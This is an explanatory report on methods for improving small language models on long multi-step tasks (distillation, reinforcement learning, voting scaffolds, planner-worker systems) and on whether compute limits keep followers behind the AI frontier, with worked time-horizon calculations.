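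## Getting longer work out of a small model

Better training and better software can greatly improve a small model's performance on long work without adding parameters. In the best recent experiments, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters gained between about 10 and 50 percentage points on multi-step tasks. But most of those tasks take tens of steps, and none of the experiments measured a time horizon. Splitting a task into tiny steps and voting on each one has let a cheap model complete more than a million steps without a mistake, though the task was a puzzle with a known solution.

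### Copying a stronger agent's work

The most direct method is distillation on complete records of work. A strong agent, the teacher, works through many training tasks, and the developer saves all its actions and tool outputs. The developer then trains the small model to predict the teacher's next action at every point in those records. The records include examples of exploring, testing and recovering from problems, which a set of questions and answers doesn't contain.

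In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tried this on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it answered 75% of the questions correctly in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but completed only 7% of tasks in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps for a user. The teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI hides Luna's full reasoning, so the researchers used its actions and the short reasoning summaries that OpenAI provides. They left the reasoning section of each training example empty and mixed in some of the student's own earlier answers on other subjects so that it wouldn't forget those subjects. After training, the student still reasoned in its own way but acted more like Luna.

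Training on 270 records covering 90 tasks raised the 4-billion-parameter student's success rate on AppWorld from 7% to 48%. A much larger set of software records raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 3% to 28%. So a good part of the student's weakness on long tasks was not due to its size. But Luna scored 89% on AppWorld and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the remaining gap is wider where consistency matters. AppWorld groups its tasks in threes, and the student completed all three in 31% of groups, compared with 82% for Luna. Size also helped, as the same training took Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters, to 59% on AppWorld.

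Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MindForge*, used much longer records, typically about 180 turns each. They gave the open model GLM-5.2 a working program and its documentation, but not the source code, and had it rewrite the program from scratch. They kept the attempts that ended with a version that could be built, repaired some of the records, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on 973 records.

On ProgramBench, which sets the same kind of task with other programs, the student went from passing 38% of hidden tests to 50%. GLM-5.2 passed 65%, GPT-5.5 57% and Claude Opus 4.7 51%. ProgramBench gives credit for unfinished programs, which makes the near tie with Opus 4.7 less impressive. The student passed more than 95% of the tests on only five of the 200 programs, and even GPT-5.5 fully completes fewer than 1% of them.

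The student's gains carried over to other kinds of software work. It improved on all seven benchmarks that it hadn't trained for, by about five points on ordinary repairs and by more on most of the longer tasks. On DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, its score rose from 2% to 16%. It also used more tool calls and tokens. On ProgramBench, its average number of tool calls per program rose from 174 to 373, and its token use from 10 million to 58 million. Because the price per token is unchanged, each task costs nearly six times as much.

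*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that an agent trained on short records and then on a well-chosen half of the long ones was more reliable than one trained on all the long ones.

### Trial and error on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. The agent attempts the same task several times and a program checks each result. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task. With n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

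1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If an agent completes a hard task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that earlier researchers used too few attempts, and so mistook a shortage of useful comparisons for a limit on what small models can learn. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts at each task in each of 90 rounds, or about 260,000 attempts. Its success rate rose from 32% to 83%, and from 20% to 66% on a separate set of tasks that includes unfamiliar apps. With eight attempts per task, the result was 16 percentage points lower.

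That puts a 14-billion-parameter model level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more general closed model from 2025, which scored 84% on the first set of tasks in a plain scaffold. This is one of the better examples of a small model matching an earlier closed model on multi-step work, but the two ran in different set-ups and only the small one was trained for this test.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to software repairs, using a single machine with eight graphics cards. The table gives the main results of both methods, as the percentage of hidden tests passed for ProgramBench and the percentage of tasks completed for the other benchmarks.

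| Model | Trained by | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | records of GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld | 7 | 48 |
| Qwen3-32B | records of GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld | 12 | 59 |
| Qwen3-4B | records of GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | records of GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | 6 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | records of GLM-5.2 | ProgramBench | 38 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | trial and error (Pu and colleagues) | AppWorld | 32 | 83 |
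| Qwen3.5-9B | trial and error (Pu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 31 | 48 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | trial and error (Liu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 47 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | trial and error (Liu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Pro | 25 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | trial and error (Liu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 56 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | trial and error (Liu and colleagues) | SWE-bench Pro | 32 | 40 |

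The 4-billion-parameter model's odds of success roughly doubled on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repairs. The model had trained only on Python programs, but it improved about as much on a later version of SWE-bench Pro that includes other languages.

Scores before training need as much scrutiny as scores after it. Qwen3.5-9B started at 31% in one study and 56% in the other. In the second study, it could use about 131,000 tokens per attempt instead of 36,000, and it ran in a slightly different scaffold. Its score before training in that study was higher than its score after training in the first. A developer with a disappointing small model should probably try a larger token budget and another scaffold before paying for training.

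Reinforcement learning is also limited by the quality of the program that checks the results. Liu and colleagues examined nearly 18,000 repair tasks that had passed the usual quality check, and found that the tests for 30% of them accepted a plausible but wrong fix. When they strengthened the tests on these tasks, the model scored 59% after 200 training steps. With the original tests, it never scored above 56% in 350 steps.

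A model's size may limit how many skills it can retain. The 4-billion-parameter model began to forget tasks it had already mastered, and its average score on a sample of them fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 over 150 further training steps. The 9-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.97 on its own sample. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep old skills while learning new ones, which is a reasonable guess but is based on only two models.

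### Mostly better recovery

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make an agent choose better actions at every step. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put Qwen3-4B and a version trained with reinforcement learning in identical situations. The trained version chose the better action in only 47% of cases on a coding task and 43% on a game of crossing a frozen lake.

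When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the result reversed, and the trained version chose better in about two thirds of cases. Starting from the same mistakes, it completed 39% of the coding tasks, compared with 23% for the original model. In terms of the compounding formula, training seems to have increased the share of errors the agent repairs but hardly changed how often it makes them.

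Recovery takes extra steps, so the trained model's advantage shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. They partly fixed this by varying the turn limit during training. The finding also means that a small model that scores much better on long tasks may be no safer with actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records from a live database.

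### A million steps without an error

A developer can correct a model's mistakes from outside instead of improving the model itself. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). When asked to write out the whole solution, leading models of 2025 usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

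The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap closed model of unpublished size that doesn't reason at length before answering.

1. A fresh call to the model receives the rules, the winning strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
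3. It repeats the same step until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It makes that move and passes the new position to the next call.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

and the chance of getting through s steps is q^s. GPT-4.1 mini made an error in roughly one answer in 1,000. Without voting, it would have practically no chance of finishing a million steps. With a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9%. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of finishing, but a lead of four would give 99%. Because reliability rises so quickly with k, a task a thousand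 times longer would need a lead of only one more vote.

The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Almost every step was settled within a few votes, although one took 18 rounds.

This is an impressive demonstration of how much inference compute and a good scaffold can help a cheap model, but most long work doesn't meet the conditions it depends on. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to work out what to do. They also knew in advance what counted as one step and what information each step needed. Asking for more moves per call would greatly increase the cost, because long answers rarely match exactly. By the paper's cost formula, if the model got 99% of moves right, asking for 500 moves per call instead of one would make the task more than 100 times as expensive.

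Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. This is easy for Hanoi, where correct moves are identical, but two correct fixes for the same software bug may share almost no code. In that case, tests can replace the vote if someone has written good ones. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers its chance of getting that step right to 23%. A model that misunderstood the whole task would have this problem at every step.

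The researchers accept most of these limits. They say early attempts to have the model split up the task as well, on multiplication of large numbers, are promising. But when Karmakar and Chatterjee used a prompt that told models to break their tasks into parts, every model they tested did worse.

The experiment also doesn't show a small model overtaking larger ones, because the larger models failed when they had to write the solution in one go and would presumably succeed with the same voting system. The researchers estimated that using one of the reasoning models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but they chose GPT-4.1 mini because its hosting was more reliable.

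### What summaries and notes can repair

A less drastic way to keep each step simple is to shorten what the model has to read. The scaffold can replace old steps with a summary, or let the agent write facts to a file and look them up later. This mainly keeps the agent from running out of context window and from rereading a long record of its own failures, which Sinha and colleagues found makes further mistakes more likely. The Hanoi system takes this to the extreme by giving each call only the current position and the last move. The model's error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew.

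But a summary of half a day's software work, unlike a Hanoi position, doesn't contain everything needed for the next step. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of long tasks that heavy summarising carries some risk to correctness. If the summary leaves out a constraint from the original instructions, the agent can't recover it by being more careful later. The agent also has to judge what is worth writing down, which a weaker model may be bad at. The note-taking tool in LOCA-bench, for example, lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score.

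Results on AppWorld allow a rough comparison of these methods. The untrained Qwen3-14B's score rose from 23% to 32% when it was allowed twice as many turns and nearly twice as much text. Pu and colleagues also list a published result of 42% for the same model with ReMe, a system that stores lessons from earlier tasks and reuses them. Their own training raised the model's score to 83%. The set-ups differ, so the exact gaps aren't reliable, but memory seems to have helped this model much less than training did.

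The larger limits helped the trained model more on unfamiliar tasks. They raised its score from 55% to 66% on the tasks that include new apps, but by only four points on the ordinary ones. The untrained model gained more than twice as much as the trained model on the ordinary tasks, but still scored far lower.

### Large planners and small workers

In a mixed system, a large model typically plans and divides the work, and small models carry out the simpler parts. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) make the best-known case for this design in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that most of an agent's model calls are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool, and don't need a general-purpose model. By "small" they mean a model that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

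"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" cites small models that did as well as much larger ones on particular skills, including an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o at calling tools. It puts the cost of running a 7-billion-parameter model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a model with 70 to 175 billion. It also estimates that specialised small models could handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle, all of which are open-source agents.

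"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" describes how to switch an agent from a large model to small ones. A company records the calls its agent makes, removes private data, groups similar calls and trains a small model on each group. It then repeats the process as new records come in. The paper suggests that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

The 40–70% estimates are the weakest part of the case. Belcak and colleagues based them on judgments about what each agent uses its model for, without replacing the calls and measuring the results. The estimates are also shares of calls, regardless of difficulty. Belcak and colleagues leave adaptive planning, debugging and unexpected errors largely to big models, and these decide whether a long task succeeds. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that favors small models just as strongly, also reserves large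 ones for complex reasoning and for combining a lot of material.

Small losses in reliability also add up. In a 50-call job where any error is fatal, a large model that gets 99.9% of calls right would finish 95% of the time. If a small model with 99% reliability handles 60% of the calls instead, the figure drops to about 73%. The cheaper system may still be the better buy if failed jobs are easy to detect and rerun, but the price per call isn't enough to determine that.

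Belcak and colleagues respond to two objections to using small models in agents. The first is that a larger model of the same generation always understands language better. They answer that training a small model for one narrow job can make up for this, and that good agents break complex problems into parts simple enough not to need broad understanding. That is fair for routine calls, but someone or something still has to break up the problem. The second objection is that large shared models may be cheaper in practice, because it's hard to keep a specialised small model busy all day. They concede that this question is still open.

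Karmakar and Chatterjee found that models with fewer than 5 billion parameters were good enough to take over following instructions and making a single tool call. But they couldn't show that any of the 16 small models they tested would reliably pass 80% of tasks with two linked calls. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cost about a third as much as GPT-5 per completed task on a rented graphics card, and about a fifteenth as much on a desktop computer. These results support the NVIDIA argument for the simplest calls but give little reason to extend it to long chains of calls.

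*MindForge* describes the reverse arrangement in SWE-Protégé, where a 7-billion-parameter model does the software work and learns when to ask a stronger model for help.

Either arrangement may be a sensible way to save money, but a high score isn't evidence that a small model has matched the frontier. If the owner of the large model withdraws access or raises its price, the system loses its planner or adviser. A distilled model like MindForge-27B needed a stronger model during training but runs without one. The 14-billion-parameter AppWorld agent depends even less on a stronger model, since it learned the AppWorld tasks from its own attempts. For a mixed system, the useful check is to run the same tasks with each model alone and report all three scores.

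## Whether more computing power is what closes the gap

Small and open models regularly reach the level of a past frontier model with less computing power than it used. Keeping up with a frontier that is still advancing is harder, and a developer whose compute stopped growing would probably fall behind on long tasks. Developers trying to catch up also depend on better data, published ideas and the outputs of the leaders' models, so compute would not be the only reason for falling behind.

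### Reaching a level that others have already reached

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives chess as an example. A computer beating world champion Garry Kasparov was once surprising, but better hardware and software now let any budget smartphone do it.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They measured how long an open model took to match the closed model that started each era of progress, using the tests people cared about at the time. Each lead lasted about half as long as the one before. OpenAI's o1-preview, which started the era of reasoning models, led for 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents, led for 4.8 months, until Kimi K2.6 passed it.

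Some later models were also much smaller than their rivals. Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the same year. In 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on short software repairs five months after Gemini's release. More compute is therefore not the only way to reach a fixed level of performance on work of this kind.

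These results don't show that developers who are behind can catch up while frontier models keep improving. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, so they had time to release about three more while Kimi K2.6 was catching up with Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

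The open models that kept up best have also grown, from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at the end of 2024 to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in July 2026. Kimi K3 has over three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, so it took over three times as much compute to pretrain if Moonshot used the same number of tokens for both. The fairly steady lag of large open models therefore doesn't show that a developer can keep up on a fixed budget. But larger models don't always perform better. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.2 and did no better in most of CAISI's tests.

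### How closely time horizons follow compute

The most direct case for compute comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. They also assume that better methods come mainly from experiments, which need compute too. If compute for training and for experiments grows in proportion, then

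growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same, and r is how much faster methods improve for each extra percentage point of growth in experimental compute. If e and r are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If the work of human researchers is included, the growth of the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

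Whitfill and colleagues estimated e at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family share the same methods. At that value, ten times as much compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. Kimi K3 has about 35 times as many active parameters as Qwen4-35B-A3B. If both had been trained on the same number of tokens with equally good methods, Kimi K3's horizon would be about five times as long.

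That fivefold figure is only a rough guide. The estimate of e comes from two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also seemed to level off for the largest models. METR put the horizon of Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in its 2025 tests, at about five minutes, so applying the same relationship to day-long tasks is a big extrapolation.

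Even taken at face value, these results don't support the word "only". Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods have made a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, with a plausible range of about 2 to 37. By their formula, a developer with constant compute and access to all the new methods would double its time horizon about every 14 or 15 months. The frontier's time horizon doubled every seven months in their data, so better methods would account for about half the growth and more compute for the other half.

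The theory is less favourable to a developer who has to find those methods alone, because experiments also need compute. Recent progress is also hard to reconcile with the theory. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is about half the one that Whitfill and colleagues started from. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, then either compute has started growing about twice as fast or the relationship has changed.

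Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability, including METR's time horizon, when reasoning models arrived, and that progress among those models was two to three times as fast as among earlier ones. But developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated in the data.

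### Reinforcement learning and access to chips

Compute probably matters more as developers train on longer tasks. The amount of compute reinforcement learning uses depends on how many attempts the agent makes and how long each one is. At a 5% success rate, an agent needs about 31 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success. If its success rate falls to 1% on a task ten times as long, it needs about 160 attempts. If each attempt also uses ten times as many tokens, the same chance of success takes about 50 times as much compute.

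These success rates are invented, and a developer can reduce the compute needed by giving credit for partial success or starting the agent partway through the task. But the compute needed can easily grow faster than the length of the task, which favours developers who have a lot of it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending, and that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November results showed no sign of that slowdown.

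Moonshot AI's reported plans are a more concrete sign of how much a follower depends on compute. The company has used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those chips. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its present pace. It might put more into each release, and its pace would then fall by less than half. Either way, Moonshot seems to expect to slow down rather than stop.

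### Better data, better methods and borrowed outputs

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as better algorithms or data reducing the training compute needed to reach the same ability. To compare the two, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). At 10^19 operations of training compute, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year.

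Small models may benefit most from better data because, as Patel and Han note, they have little capacity to waste on bad text. But the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and the experiments covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han also think that measuring efficiency understates the value of better designs, whose main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible. A developer who can't afford such a run benefits less from those designs.

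OpenAI's models are stronger evidence that long-task ability can grow without better pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet on METR's enlarged suite, one version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes and GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, about 60 times as long.

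Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Those stages also use compute, so this is evidence against the importance of pretraining compute rather than of compute in general. The loss data is also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during the period, the test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

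Followers can also copy by distilling stronger models and using published ideas, which spare them many failed experiments. Knowing that a level is reachable helps too. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the compute needed to reach a level someone has already reached may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a small model could make up a 35-fold disadvantage in compute in about ten months, compared with almost three years at 3.5-fold a year.

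Ten months is close to the lag of the small Qwen3.5 model on Epoch AI's index, but the match may be a coincidence. A commenter pointed out that the post's method gives yearly rates from 1.2 to more than 10^16, depending on which models it includes. Still, the shorter lag suggests that small models benefit from more than the general improvement in methods. Distillation and longer training are likely reasons.

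Leading developers can make copying harder by keeping their ideas secret. Anthropic let METR assess how much AI was speeding up its research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If more ideas stay secret, followers will need more compute to rediscover them.

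### Diminishing returns, and why they don't settle the matter

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make the best-known argument that followers will catch up in the end. By "meek models" they mean models from developers with limited compute. Pretraining loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows:

loss = k × C^(−α)

Here k is a constant, α is between 0 and 1, and C is effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more calculation. The formula omits the part of the loss that no model can remove. Better hardware and methods keep raising C even for a developer on a fixed budget. The leader's C grows faster, but both developers' losses approach the same minimum, so the difference between them grows for a while and then shrinks towards zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even companies able to scale exponentially faster than others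 will eventually have little advantage in ability.

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote that paper, showed that the conclusion depends on the measure. They proved that the gap eventually closes on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly with compute. Time horizons grow much faster than that, so a gap in time horizons persists.

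The table compares two hypothetical developers that both start with a 50% time horizon of one hour. The leader doubles its horizon every seven months. The follower, with fixed compute but access to every new method, doubles its horizon every 14.6 months. The success rates come from METR's curve, assuming it keeps the slope it had for o3.

| Years later | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
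|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 11 hours | 3 hours | 90% | 74% |
| 4 | 116 hours | 10 hours | 99% | 89% |
| 6 | 1,250 hours | 30 hours | 99.8% | 96% |

On one-hour tasks, the follower falls behind and then almost catches up. The two horizons start out equal, but by the end of the same six years the leader's is about 41 times as long as the follower's. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would read these results differently. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the follower's model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible, so the leader's model will always be more useful.

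This also affects what chip restrictions can achieve. For a harmful task of fixed difficulty, such as reproducing a known software vulnerability, Fogelson and colleagues expect compute limits to delay a rival rather than stop it. Where longer or harder work is always more valuable, the same limits could preserve a lead for as long as they hold.

Their theory explains the direction of these trends better than the size. By the compounding formula, doubling a horizon requires halving the error rate, which in their theory takes about 90 times as much training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from real models that it takes 4.6 times as much.

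More inference compute is unlikely to close the gap completely. Fogelson and colleagues cite work by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's time horizon. A small model that can write 35 tokens for each one from Kimi K3 should therefore gain something from the extra tokens, but probably much less than a 35-fold difference in compute suggests.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

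The argument for catching up assumes that better methods help every developer about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), also led by Gundlach, found that many methods don't. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarizes the main results. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is about six times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10^15 operations of training compute and about 28 times as efficient at 10^17. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data makes no difference at 10^20 operations but gives a gain of about tenfold or more at frontier scale.

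From 2017 to 2025, better methods made compute about 21,400 times as effective for a developer that scaled up along with the frontier, but only 155 times as effective for one that stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months for the first developer and every 13 months for the second. Most of the smaller gain came from the transformer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple formula for an extreme case:

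ability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. When both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 does not increase ability unless T also rises. A developer that cannot increase its training compute would therefore gain nothing from the leaders' newer algorithms, even if it had access to all of them.

Real methods are less extreme. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself raises the possibility that developers found so many that favour large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If compute were capped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work below the cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the effect is large when progress is measured against the methods of 2017, but probably small when a company measures its progress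 every few months. That makes it less of an obstacle to a follower that is only a few months behind.

A model with few parameters may still have taken a lot of compute to train. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 8 × 10^24 operations, roughly eight million times the 10^18 in the comparison. The findings on scale are mainly bad news for developers with little training compute, and matter less for a rich developer that chooses to make a small model.

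It is unclear whether reinforcement learning follows the same pattern. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to succeed sometimes to learn from its successes, and several studies found that small models stop improving at a lower level. But Pu and colleagues got large gains from a 14-billion-parameter model by giving it more attempts, so some apparent limits of small models may be due to the training budget.

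### A frontier that may be speeding up

If the frontier is accelerating, a follower has to improve faster to keep the same lag. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithmic measure of loss that OpenAI uses fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. They call the acceleration very striking and discuss what other data would help to explain it.

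Followers with capped compute can't copy the jump if it came mainly from more compute, but they can if it came from better methods, once they learn what those are. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models with compute it already had. On this account, methods and compute both contributed, and part of the jump was OpenAI making up for lost time.

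That seems at least as plausible as a lasting change in the rate of progress, and loss data from one company can't rule it out. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's loss curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. So neither curve measures the effect of reinforcement learning, which has probably improved performance on long tasks more than any other stage of training.

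AI systems that help with research may be another cause. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR assessed Anthropic and found that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the strongest claims that compute holds back research, but still thinks a compute bottleneck could come later. Davidson's reason is that extra labour from AI sped up progress without hitting such a limit.

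A leading developer can use its best model in its own research before anyone else has access to it, which puts followers at a disadvantage beyond any shortage of chips. But running many copies of a model takes a lot of inference compute, so a developer with few chips would gain less even from an equally good model.

### A capped developer behind a paused frontier

Suppose the leading companies stopped training stronger models, while a developer with limited compute carried on. If its time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

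time to catch up = doubling time × log2(frontier horizon / own horizon)

A follower with a 9-hour horizon would have to triple it, which takes 1.58 doublings, to match a frontier model at 27 hours, METR's highest published figure. If the follower's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as the frontier's has been doing, it would reach 27 hours in 5.7 months. At half that pace, it would take 11.4 months.

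| Follower's horizon at the start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7.2 months | Every 14.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 hours | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 14.4 months |
| 9 hours | 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 22.8 months |
| 2.7 hours | 12.0 months | 23.9 months | 47.8 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR hasn't published a 9-hour horizon for any open model, although a threefold gap is within the range that earlier lags imply for the best open models. Nobody knows which row, if any, fits a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B. Half pace is a reasonable guess for a capped developer because it matches both Moonshot's reported expectation and Whitfill and colleagues' result for fixed compute with full access to new methods.

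Without the pause, the same follower never catches up. At half the frontier's pace, it still reaches the frontier's original 27 hours after 11.4 months, but by then the frontier, doubling every 3.6 months, has reached 243 hours, and the gap has grown from threefold to ninefold.

The calculation also assumes that the follower's progress is its own. If a share s of its progress, counted in doublings, came from the leaders' new outputs and published ideas, and both stop with the pause, the time becomes

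time to catch up = doubling time × log2(frontier horizon / own horizon) / (1 − s)

If a follower had a doubling time of 3.6 months before the pause and half of its progress came from the leaders, it would need 11.4 months instead of 5.7. If three quarters came from the leaders, it would need almost 23 months. It would also need almost 23 months if the cap on compute had already halved its pace and half of the remaining progress came from the leaders.

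However, followers might not stop borrowing progress at once, because they could keep learning from the 27-hour model's outputs if the public could still use it. If the follower kept its full pace up to 18 hours and then slowed to half pace as it ran out of things to copy, it would catch up in about 7.8 months. If the leaders withdrew the model or blocked distillation when they paused, the slowdown would start immediately.

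Errors in METR's measurements largely cancel out in the ratio of horizons, so they affect this result less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found a shift of under 10% in doubling times, which would change 5.7 months by about half a month at most. Nguyen and Fithian found that for tasks that take humans more than about 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so counting doublings is reasonable for tasks of several hours. Few tasks are as long as 27 hours, so there is little data to check this at that length.

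A constant doubling time is the more doubtful assumption. Whitfill and colleagues theorize that methods improve more slowly when the compute for experiments stops growing. If so, a developer with a fixed compute cap and no leaders to learn from would take longer to achieve each successive doubling.
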